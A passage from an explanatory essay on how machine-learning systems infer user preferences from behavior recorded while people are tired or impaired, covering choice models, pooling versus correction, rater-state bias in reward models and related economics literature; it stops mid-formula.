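# Learning user preferences from behavior recorded while users are tired or impaired

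## How systems learn preferences from behavior, and how a person's state enters the record

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's behavior, such as what they click, buy, rate, choose or ask for, to infer what they want. Recommender systems and chat assistants both rely on it. But people choose differently when they are tired, hungry, stressed, craving something or drunk, and a learning system must either account for this or treat those choices like all the rest.

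Suppose a user, Helen, talks to an assistant twice a day. She asks about the same sorts of things each time, but around midnight she wants three sentences at most, and at eight in the morning she wants a long answer with the reasoning and the exceptions. After a month, the record holds thirty requests of each kind. A designer who wants the assistant to suit Helen has to decide what the midnight requests are evidence of.

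Here, a state means a person's temporary physical or mental condition when choosing, such as fatigue, hunger, stress or intoxication. An impaired state, such as sleep deprivation or drunkenness, reduces attention, self-control or judgment. The rested state is the unimpaired condition used for comparison, though the choices people make in it are not necessarily right.

### What the systems record

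Clicks and purchases are easy to collect but reveal little about why users made them. For example, *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) describes how a clickbait headline can earn a click now but leave the user less happy with the service, so that she clicks less later. Systems log a click at midnight in the same form as a click at noon.

Some recommender research accounts for changes in the user. The model in *Optimal Recommendation to Users that React* (2016) includes a hidden user state, such as fatigue or stimulation, that shifts with each recommendation, and the algorithm has to learn without knowing which state produced which response. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023), the same kinds of content earned different average rewards when readers got them in rotation than when they got one kind repeatedly, so preferences changed even within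 a short time. In this literature, however, "fatigue" can mean boredom rather than tiredness. In *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models*, for example, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2020) discount an item's appeal by how many similar items the user has already seen.

Ratings and pairwise comparisons are more deliberate. Someone gives a film four stars, or reads two answers and marks the better one. Developers of language models collect large numbers of these comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which scores options by how much people prefer them. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people who compare the answers get tired too. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list fatigue and boredom among the reasons why the order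 of the questions can change the answers. They also point out that the usual methods assume people have stable preferences before they are asked, while psychologists find that people often construct their preferences as they answer.

A rested person's rating can still reflect an earlier state. Schilbach (2020), in *State-dependent preferences, projection and attribution bias*, describes attribution bias, in which people judge a thing too much by the state they were in when they experienced it. They are more likely to give a low rating to a film they watched while tired, and checking that they are rested when they rate it would not catch this.

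Stored memory is the record that matters most for Helen. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, which the system wrote only on a strong cue such as "remember that". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that assembles an account of the user from many past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents the 2026 version, which covers implicit preferences as well as instructions and revises entries over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore". OpenAI's score for following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. A score of that kind would rise when the system applies what the user has expressed, including a preference Helen expressed on a bad night.

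ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context is likely to improve the response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Google describes a similar selection step for Gemini.

Claude's memory now updates during the chat instead of summarizing conversations after they end. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced the change in August 2026. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists "communication preferences and working style" among the things Claude remembers. Health topics stay out of memory unless the user opts in. So Helen's preference for short answers is the kind of thing Claude saves by default, and her remark that she has slept badly for weeks probably is not. There are good privacy reasons for that default, but it may mean that Claude keeps the preference and loses the explanation. Helen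 can read, edit or delete the entry if she thinks to look.

Several research groups have noticed that memory entries lack this kind of context. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, object that existing systems store claims about a user without evidence, scope or status, so that an instruction for one occasion looks the same as a standing preference. Their system records all three in each entry. An order for oat milk, for example, gets the scope "this delivery only". Helen's entry might record a preference for short answers, with thirty requests as evidence, "after 11 p.m." as the scope and "active" as the status. *QUMem* (2026) similarly separates current preferences from obsolete ones and from ones that belong to a particular context.

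A correct scope helps only if the assistant acts on it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations with the same stored preference and the same request but different circumstances, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two. The difference is the user's physical state in 191 pairs and her emotional state in 72. When eight recent models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs that the researchers scored, and got both answers right in only 3.6% to 18.3%. One test user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn; Claude Opus 5 told her to skip the urn and find another shop. Most of the models did much better when choosing from four prepared replies, so they can often recognize that a preference does not fit and still write as if it did. The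 situations are synthetic and these rates cover all eight kinds of circumstance together, so they bear on tiredness only indirectly. The benchmark also puts the circumstances into the conversation, while Helen's assistant may have only a timestamp to go on.

### The standard choice model

To get from choices to preferences, a learner needs an assumption about how the one produces the other. The usual one is the logistic choice model, which for pairs also has the name Bradley–Terry:

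P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, meaning how much the person values them, and β measures how consistently she picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random. When the rewards differ by one unit, she picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. The formula follows from assuming that she perceives each option's value with a random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one longer tail), and picks whichever option looks better at that moment.

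Fitting the model means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Fitting it in its plain form requires assuming that the same rewards underlie the whole record, that the person is equally consistent throughout, and that nothing except reward makes her favor one option over another. Under these assumptions, her errors are random and more frequent when the options are close in reward.

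β and the reward difference enter the formula only as a product, so a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can leave the same record as a person with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Researchers can estimate β separately by asking questions to which they already know the person's answer, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that most tasks offer no such questions. They leave the question of how β varies with fatigue to future research.

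Suppose Helen picks the short answer 90% of the time at midnight and the long one 90% of the time in the morning. With β = 1, that is a reward difference of about 2.2 units in favor of short answers at midnight and the same amount in favor of long ones in the morning. Pooling means fitting one set of preferences to all her choices without recording her state. If the record holds equal numbers of midnight and morning choices, the pooled fit gives a difference of zero, which implies that Helen does not care about length. If two thirds of the choices come from midnight, the fit gives a mild preference for short answers, about 0.55 units, at every hour. Neither result describes Helen at any time of day, and more data with the same mix would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

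### Visceral factors, and hot and cold states

The psychology behind much of this goes back to the economist George Loewenstein. In *Out of Control* (1996), he argued that people knowingly act against their own interest because of what he called visceral factors, such as hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods and emotions, and drug cravings. By definition, a visceral factor feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and changes how much a person wants particular things. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive and some other pursuits less so.

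Loewenstein distinguished visceral factors from tastes. Visceral factors change quickly with circumstances, such as how long ago someone ate, and leave no lasting change in what the person is disposed to do after they pass. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection. A learner that stores "prefers short answers" is treating the preference as a taste, when it may have been the effect of a visceral factor.

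In this account, behavior depends heavily on how strong the visceral factor is. Someone slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early to catch up on rest. Someone sleepier may sleep in, and may put the alarm clock across the room to prevent it. At the extreme, people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. Loewenstein wrote of the "hot" end of this range and of "cool" settings, where people act close to what they see as their interest. The common terms are now hot state, for being under the influence of a strong visceral factor, and cold state, for being free of one. Drunkenness fits this scheme less well than hunger does, because it mainly affects judgment rather than creating a desire for a particular thing. Sleepiness both makes a person want sleep and impairs her thinking.

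One of his examples is close to Helen's case. Lawyers who take depositions ask the harmless background questions while the witness is fresh and save the damaging ones until the witness tires and starts to make mistakes, or concessions "just for the sake of ending the questioning". A tired person can answer partly to make the questions stop. The same may be true of people who label data or talk to assistants, though the example is only an anecdote.

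### Four ways a state can alter a choice

Suppose, then, that Helen chooses differently at midnight. At least four different things could be going on.

Helen may be choosing more randomly when she is tired, which the model represents as a lower β. If she prefers long answers by two units at all hours, she picks the long answer 88% of the time at β = 1 and 62% of the time if tiredness cuts β to 0.25. Her midnight choices still favor long answers, so the learner can keep them and give them less weight. With these numbers, and if the learner knows both values of β, one morning comparison carries about as much information as seven midnight ones. A learner that ignores the drop in β will underestimate how much she cares about whatever comes up mainly at night. Randomness can bring her down to an even split between short and long answers but never past it, so there must be another explanation if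 she asks for short answers on nine nights out of ten.

When Helen is tired, her choices may come from habit or a default. Thinking takes more effort, so she does less of it. *Neuroeconomics* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) describes how much of the brain's work runs automatically, faster than deliberation and with little or no feeling of effort, and these processes presumably guide her choices when she deliberates less. She types "keep it short" because she has typed it every night since March, or she leaves the length setting wherever the app put it. Her errors then all lean toward the habitual or default choice, so giving these records less weight would shrink the mistake without correcting it. The learner has to estimate the default's influence separately, for instance by varying the default or the order of the options and checking whether her choices change. If they do, the record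 partly reflects the designer's settings.

Alternatively, the short answer may serve Helen better at midnight, when she is in bed, will be asleep in ten minutes, and has no use for four paragraphs. In that case, r itself differs between the two states and there is no error to correct. The learner should keep two sets of rewards and use the one that fits the hour. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a similar model from robotics, which gives one driver separate reward functions for calm and rushed driving, along with probabilities of moving between the modes. Discounting Helen's midnight choices would be a mistake here, since they are the best evidence of what she needs at midnight.

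Finally, Helen may misjudge what will serve her later. At midnight she asks for three sentences about a lease that she will sign at nine. The short answer suits her at the time but leaves out the penalty clause. Or, while half asleep, she tells the assistant to keep every answer short from now on, including in the mornings. Loewenstein gives the example of people who fall ill, cancel their appointments for later in the week, and feel fine the next day. Economists call one general form of this error projection bias, the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will. The learner could follow such a request that night without applying it to other hours. It could also look at what happens afterward, such as whether Helen comes back at ten asking about penalties, or ask her again when she is awake. Her morning answer also depends on the state she is in, and whether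 it should take priority is part of the dispute.

A single log line such as "user requested short answer, 00:14" could reflect habit, a real change in what the user wants, misjudgment, or noise. Measuring how strongly tiredness or alcohol produces each effect requires experiments.

### Four views on how the behavior should count

People take four broad positions on this problem. Some think the learner should count Helen's midnight requests exactly as it counts her morning ones, because both are equally her behavior. Others think it should correct the midnight requests toward what she wants when she is rested. A third group considers the midnight requests good evidence of what Helen wants at midnight but not at any other hour, so the learner should keep separate preferences for each state. A fourth group thinks Helen should say which of her states governs, and the assistant should do as she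 directs.

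## The view that all behavior should count alike

On the simplest view, Helen's thirty midnight requests and thirty morning requests are sixty observations of one person, and the learner should pool them. Pooling is also the default, because preference datasets rarely include the person's state, but there are serious arguments for it.

One statistical argument is that if tiredness only makes a user's choices more random, more data should still reveal her preferences. People choose inconsistently even when they are not tired or impaired. According to Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, someone who faces the same two options twice within a few minutes has about a 25% chance of choosing differently the second time. A person who picks her preferred option 85% of the time would produce roughly that figure, and her preference would be obvious over a hundred repetitions.

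Pooling also seems to spare the designer from judging which of Helen's states is the real one, a question that may have no right answer. Sugden describes an experiment in which people heard an annoying noise, considered a hypothetical payment made up of the first three digits of their social security number, and then named the payment they would want for hearing the noise again. People with numbers above the median asked for 60% more than the others. An irrelevant number had influenced their prices, but no single price was a mistake, and Sugden suggests that there may be no truer underlying price. Helen may likewise have no truer underlying preference about the length of her answers.

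Finally, people are responsible for what they choose, tired or not, and a designer who discounts some of their choices is overruling them.

Economists have long taken choices at face value. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. If a preference is just a pattern of choice, a tired choice cannot misrepresent it. Economists largely did not follow him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they kept using people's choices to measure their interests. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that economists can justify this practice without assuming that people are rational. They can appeal to respect for people's autonomy, or to doubt about how well an outsider can know what is good for them. A designer who counts all behavior alike could give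 either reason.

### Sugden's responsible agent

Sugden begins his defense of unstable preferences with an example in which he is thirsty on a hot day, passes a chilled cabinet of sweet drinks, and buys one. He acknowledges that he normally dislikes sweet drinks and would not have bought this one from a lower shelf, but he still values being able to have it.

Sugden's main example is Joe, whose mood varies randomly between happy and unhappy. Joe likes risk when he is unhappy and avoids it when he is happy. He can buy a lottery ticket for £11, with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. If he buys it while unhappy and sells it while happy, he loses £2, which he would dislike in either mood. Unhappy Joe would therefore like to remove the option to sell, and happy Joe would like to remove the option to buy. Sugden shows that if an economist scores the outcomes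 by either mood's preferences, or by any weighted average of the two, one of these restrictions always scores higher than leaving Joe free to buy and sell.

To resist that conclusion, Sugden defines Joe as whoever is choosing at each moment, with no further self to judge between the two moods. Joe bought when he wanted to buy, and later sold when he wanted to sell. He values the opportunity to act on his preferences as he feels them, and a restriction takes away some of that opportunity.

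Sugden calls a person who thinks like this a responsible agent. She regards the preferences she will act on in future as her own, even if she does not know what they will be and would not choose them now. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he compares this to choosing a pension at thirty. The saver can know that a bigger pension is better without deciding whether she will spend it at eighty on a cruise or on a home for stray dogs. Similarly, at eight in the morning Helen can want an assistant that will do what she asks at midnight, without having any opinion about which answers she will prefer then.

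The obvious objection is that people often want to restrict themselves. Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, argues that the responsible agent is a poor role model because she dismisses every kind of self-constraint. In his reply, which has the same title, Sugden concedes that some people would choose outside constraints, for example against an impulse to consume something addictive, but he thinks such cases are exceptional. He had already made an exception for alcohol in his 2005 paper, where he argued that someone who enjoys a drink may support laws that limit drunk people's ability to make decisions with serious long-term consequences. He suggests treating a passing preference that the person disavows as if it belonged to someone else. So his argument protects Helen's midnight requests only if she does not disavow them on reflection, and it may not protect drunken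 ones at all.

Sugden also doubts that people have purified preferences, meaning the preferences they would have without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. Thoma accepts much of this but denies that it leads to Sugden's conclusion. An economist could set aside only the choices in which someone plainly misunderstood the options, and then call option A better than option B if the person never picks B when both are available. If the remaining choices conflict, the economist leaves the question open. For Helen, that would mean leaving open whether short answers are better, whereas a pooled fit always produces a number.

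There is a bigger problem with using Sugden to defend pooling, though he was not writing about machine learning. He argues for giving Joe what he wants when he wants it, but a learner that pools Helen's midnight and morning requests may give her medium answers at both hours, when she asked for them at neither. Sugden's argument supports following her midnight requests in full at midnight, but gives no reason to apply them at eight in the morning. It also fits users better than it fits the raters who compare answers for a reward model, because Joe loses his own £2, while a tired rater who picks the worse answer affects an assistant that strangers will use.

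### When errors average out

The statistical argument is easier to test. In the earlier example, tiredness changed only Helen's β, cutting it from 1 to 0.25, and her choices of the long answer fell from 88% to 62%. If the record holds equal numbers of rested and tired choices, she chooses the long answer 75% of the time overall, and the learner infers a difference of 1.1 units instead of 2. Long answers still rank first, as they would with any mix of the two states, because any average of two figures above 50% is also above 50%.

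The same holds for a longer list of options if every pair comes up in the same mix of states. If not, a lower β alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose Helen values a numbered list one unit more than a plain paragraph, and a table two units more. She compares lists with paragraphs in the morning and tables with paragraphs at night, and never sees a list beside a table. She picks the list 73% of the time and the table 62%. The learner gives the list a lead of 1 over the paragraph and the table a lead of 0.5, so it wrongly ranks the list above the table. Real logs could easily have this problem, since people do different things at night.

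*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general result about averaging. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's input. If hidden context only adds noise to the value of each option, and the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, then the learner correctly ranks the options by their average value, apart from some unusual distributions. Errors therefore average out if they affect all the options alike, but tiredness probably doesn't in Helen's case, because a long answer takes more effort to read than a short one.

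Here is what can happen when it fails. Suppose 70% of Helen's comparisons come from rested hours, when she favors detailed answers with probability 0.6. The other 30% come from tired hours, when she favors them with probability 0.1. The pooled figure is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

and the learner ranks brief answers higher, although Helen preferred detailed ones in the state that produced most of the data. With these probabilities, the ranking flips once tired comparisons make up more than a fifth of the record.

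Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. If the assistant can have only one setting, brief may be the right one. Assuming β is 1 in both states, Helen prefers detail by about 0.4 units when rested and brevity by about 2.2 when tired, so brevity also wins on the weighted average, which is a fair point in favor of pooling. But an assistant with a clock can have two settings, and then the pooled ranking is wrong for Helen's rested hours.

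### Pooling as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues also work out what a standard learner does with hidden context in general. An unrecorded state is a clear case of hidden context. In a similar example of theirs, raters' preferences depend on the day of the week and the learner ignores the date. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a learner flexible enough to give each option any score. Under these conditions, the learner ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others. Each of Helen's states acts like a bloc of voters whose share of the votes equals its share of the comparisons.

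Suppose Helen makes 60% of her comparisons when rested and ranks detailed answers first, medium ones second and one-line answers last. She makes the other 40% when tired, and then ranks medium first, one-line second and detailed last. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she never makes a random error. Each row shows how often one kind of answer wins:

| Answer | Against detailed | Against medium | Against one-line | Average |
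| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| One-line | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learner ranks medium-length answers first, although users choose detailed answers over them in 60% of direct comparisons. If the designer removes the one-line answer from the test, the learner ranks detailed answers first. So the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third was offered.

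Borda count also gives too little weight to strong needs that arise rarely. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the learner leaves it out, even though the information matters enormously to a minority. Something similar could happen within one person. If Helen has a migraine one evening in twenty, pooling gives those evenings about a twentieth of the votes, however badly she needs short answers then.

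Pooling weights each of Helen's states by the number of comparisons it produced, which depends partly on when the app asks for feedback. If a designer moves the feedback prompt from noon to 11 p.m., the comparisons Helen makes while tired get more total weight, even though nobody decided that they should. This weakens the claim that pooling avoids ranking her states.

### Raters in an altered state

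Reward models pool the judgments of many raters, so the same arithmetic applies to the raters' states. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through what would happen if stress or distress changed what some raters prefer. Let f be the share of judgments that come from raters in the altered state, and δ the change the state makes in the probability of preferring a given answer. The overall probability then shifts by f × δ. In Helen's reversal, f was 0.3 and δ was −0.5, so the probability shifted by −0.15, from 0.6 to 0.45.

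In their milder example, a fifth of the judgments come from affected raters, whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of two answers. This shifts that answer's overall share by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. If the raters would otherwise split evenly, its share rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward difference rises from zero to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

This shift is small for any one pair of answers, but it may recur across thousands of similar pairs, and training can amplify it. Training includes a penalty of strength λ that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. In an idealized version, the shift multiplies the odds of the favored answer by exp(0.12/λ), so the odds more than triple when λ is 0.1.

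Raters often work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same upsetting material, so their states may rise and fall together. It is tempting to think that this makes the bias larger. In the model it does not, because the expected average of a set of judgments is the same whether or not they are correlated. What correlation reduces is the amount of independent information. For N raters in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ within each group and one judgment per rater, the effective number of judgments is

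N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the sample is equivalent to about 48 independent judgments. The margin of error on an even split is then about 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 independent judgments. A shift of 3 points would be just about detectable with the larger number but not with 48. Testing the reward model on fresh judgments from the same raters would not help, because those judgments would contain the same shift.

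This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured f, δ or the correlation in any group of raters, and most of the evidence they cite on strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation. They expect strained raters to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They plan to give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and check whether that style appears mainly in response to the distressing ones. A pilot would apply the measures to three training stages of one open model. It could show that the measures work, but not that raters' states caused the style. Showing causation would require records of individual raters over time, which companies keep private, or experiments that put raters under stress.

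### Inconsistent raters

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a related problem, inconsistency, changes pooled judgments. They looked for people who gave very different scores to the same or nearly the same material. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests, worded differently, for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

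Averaging does not fix this, because the inconsistent raters' scores differed systematically from everyone else's. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, the choice of raters can change the pooled judgment. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority judgment on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

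This analysis did not measure fatigue, since it had no record of whether anyone was tired. Among 44 cases in which a rater scored identical material inconsistently, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 57% to the rater having no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. Inconsistency also persisted among raters who passed attention checks. A rested person may score greetings at random because she does not care about them. Tired people can also be consistent. Helen, who asks for short answers on nine nights out of ten, would pass most tests of consistency, so a filter of this kind would leave her midnight requests in the data. The filter also removes everything a person contributed, even though people are tired only some of the time.

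### Whether a correction would do better

A defender of pooling can accept that these examples show pooling can go wrong and still object to correcting for it, because a correction can go wrong too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. The filter changed the verdict on nearly a fifth of the prompts, and without an independent standard of harm, nobody can say how many of those changes were improvements.

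Correcting for tiredness can make the learner's conclusions worse. Suppose Helen prefers brief answers 60% of the time in every state. The designer cannot observe tiredness, so he treats a preference for brevity as a sign of it, and his filter removes half of her choices in favor of brief answers. Out of every hundred choices, 30 for brief answers remain against 40 for detailed ones, and the learner wrongly concludes that Helen prefers detail, which it would not have done from the unfiltered record. And if tiredness only lowers β, and every pair of answers is compared in the same mix of states, removing the choices made while tired discards information without improving the ranking.

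Siththaranjan and colleagues report a case in which a correction helped. They used a dataset in which half the comparisons reflect which answer is more helpful and the other half which is less harmful, with no labels to distinguish the two kinds. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. Their alternative learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they trained it on the mixture and ranked answers by the low end of that range, the harmful reply came out ahead for 13.4% of the prompts, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

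This method did not need labels to tell the comparisons apart, so in principle it could also detect an unrecorded state. But the researchers knew in advance that the safe reply was the right one, and no one has that knowledge about Helen. Her critics assume that the detailed answer is right for her, and a defender of pooling can ask how they know. One way to find out would be to train one assistant on her pooled record and another on a corrected one, let her use each for a few weeks, and ask her both at midnight and in the morning which she prefers to keep.

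## The view that behavior should be corrected toward what the rested person wants

Supporters of correction think Helen can decide whether the detailed answer is right for her, but that she shouldn't decide at midnight. They think the learner should use her behavior to infer what she wants when she is rested and thinking clearly, and the assistant should give her that.

The economist John Harsanyi set out the classic version of this view. He held that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for her, but he also thought it absurd that we should have as strong a duty to satisfy unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. He therefore distinguished manifest preferences, which show in behavior and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning, or emotions strong enough to hinder rational choice, from true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if she knew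 all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi argued that when we say someone wants something bad for her, we can only mean that it conflicts with what she herself prefers at some deeper level.

Sleep can improve Helen's state of mind without giving her the facts she needs. At eight in the morning she may be wide awake and still not know that leases contain penalty clauses, or she may be rushing for a train. Correcting toward what she wants when rested is therefore a much more modest goal than finding her true preferences. It is also more practical, because Helen is sometimes rested and a designer can ask her questions then.

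### Setting aside suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, wanted to judge people's welfare from their choices alone, without a theory of why people make them. They describe each choice as a set of options plus an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are. Examples are which option is the default and when the person chooses. Like Thoma, they rank option A above option B only if the person never picks B when A is available, which leaves Helen's short and long answers unranked.

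To get further, an analyst has to throw some choices out. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, summarize Bernheim and Rangel's test, under which a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information, or carry out what she meant to do. If tiredness impairs Helen in this way, the analyst drops her midnight choices and the long answer wins, or nearly wins. She still picks the short answer one morning in ten, so a learner would have to relax "never" to "rarely".

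But tiredness may not be an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel say that hunger isn't one. They treat it as part of what makes an option good or bad, so a full description of a meal plan includes what the person eats when hungry and what she eats when full. To separate ancillary conditions from features of the option, they imagine someone else choosing on the person's behalf. A car's color belongs to the option because it stays the same whoever chooses, while the moment of choosing is an ancillary condition because it refers to the chooser.

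The test fits Helen's case well because an assistant often does choose on her behalf. If the assistant picks the length of an answer that she will read at midnight, she will be sleepy while she reads it, whoever picked. Her sleepiness is therefore part of the option, and her midnight requests are good evidence about it. But if she is half asleep when she tells the assistant to keep the morning answers short as well, she will be awake when she reads them. Her sleepiness affected only the choice, so that instruction is suspect. Applied this way, the rule supports correcting much less of Helen's record than it first seemed to.

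Bernheim and Rangel also decline to say which choice to trust when people change their minds as a reward gets close. Some would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

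### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) make the case for correction to people who build learning systems. Their example is a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner knows he can't resist Doritos, so he has always kept only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records only that he finishes every bag, so it replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more of those. He ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to. The algorithm predicts what he eats very well, but he bought the pantry so that it would learn what he likes.

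Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The designer cares about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgment, but has only the behavior that state helped produce. Inferring the state from the behavior requires a theory of how the state leads to the behavior. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to sonar, where a crew measures how long a sound takes to return and uses the physics of sound in water to calculate a distance. If the crew has the wrong speed of sound, recording more echoes won't correct the error.

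By "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, and they admit that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. They discuss tiredness in the case of software that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' past diagnoses, including those made at the end of a long shift. As far as they know, the developers of such systems typically don't record how many hours the doctor had worked.

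The best real-world evidence for this view comes from an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, the News Feed ranked Black friends' posts lower for white users and white friends' posts lower for Black users, and in India it did the same with Hindu and Muslim friends. When asked, users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends didn't show this pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. So quick behavior can differ from considered answers in a consistent direction, and an algorithm can learn that difference. But being hurried isn't the same as being tired, and the researchers didn't measure fatigue in the audit.

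Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that training makes the problem worse. Fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than reflective judgments because they are more frequent and more consistent, so a system trained to predict behavior will concentrate on them. It then shows people more of whatever triggers those reactions and learns from how they respond. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it suggests that a learner might fit Helen's midnight habits better than her morning ones because she thinks less at night.

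### Modeling the mistake

One way to infer preferences from flawed choices is to write the mistake as a formula and then ask which preferences, combined with that mistake, would have produced the choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for temptation. Its simulated people walk around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be very attractive at first and much less so afterward.

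The model starts from a person who usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, much as in the logistic choice model. It then divides any reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 she changes her mind and takes the $100. Some of the simulated people don't anticipate such changes. They set out for the café by the shortest route, pass a donut store and go in. Others anticipate the change and take a longer route that avoids the store.

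The program infers preferences by comparing many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness. It calculates how likely the observed walks are under each combination, then uses Bayes' rule to convert these likelihoods into probabilities for the combinations. In one test, a person ended up at the donut store twice and then at the café once, by a longer route. A learner that ignores temptation infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. Of 50 people shown the same walks, 54% also thought she preferred the café.

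Neither figure is impressive. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. These human guesses were also the study's only standard of correctness, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better one. Still, the example shows that modeling a bias can reverse the conclusion a learner would reach by counting choices.

The same method could work for tiredness. Suppose Helen's detailed answers run 400 words longer than her short ones, and she prefers the detailed ones by 2.2 units in the morning but the short ones by 2.2 units at midnight. A designer who believes that tiredness makes text seem more burdensome than it is can attribute this 4.4-unit swing to that effect, which works out to 1.1 units per 100 words. Helen also chooses whether to include a 100-word example, but only at midnight. She says yes 40% of the time, which is a preference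 of about 0.4 units against it. Adding back 1.1 units gives 0.7 in favor, so the learner predicts that a rested Helen would want the example about two times in three.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from choices that suggest the opposite, and it depends on the designer's belief that the 1.1 units are a mistake. If reading really is harder for Helen at midnight, the same numbers reflect a real change in what suits her. Her choices fit both explanations equally well.

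### Separating temptation from lasting value

Recommender researchers have tried a simpler approach that doesn't require a theory of how people plan. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modeled a user as two selves to explain why people can't stop consuming tempting content even though they can see it does little for them. Their model is about how long people stay on a platform. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, adapted the idea to which items people pick. They give each item two values for each user: enrichment, u, which is what she gets out of it, and temptation, v, which is its immediate pull. Her choices and her ratings mix the two in different proportions:

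choice score = λC · u + (1 − λC) · v

rating score = λF · u + (1 − λF) · v

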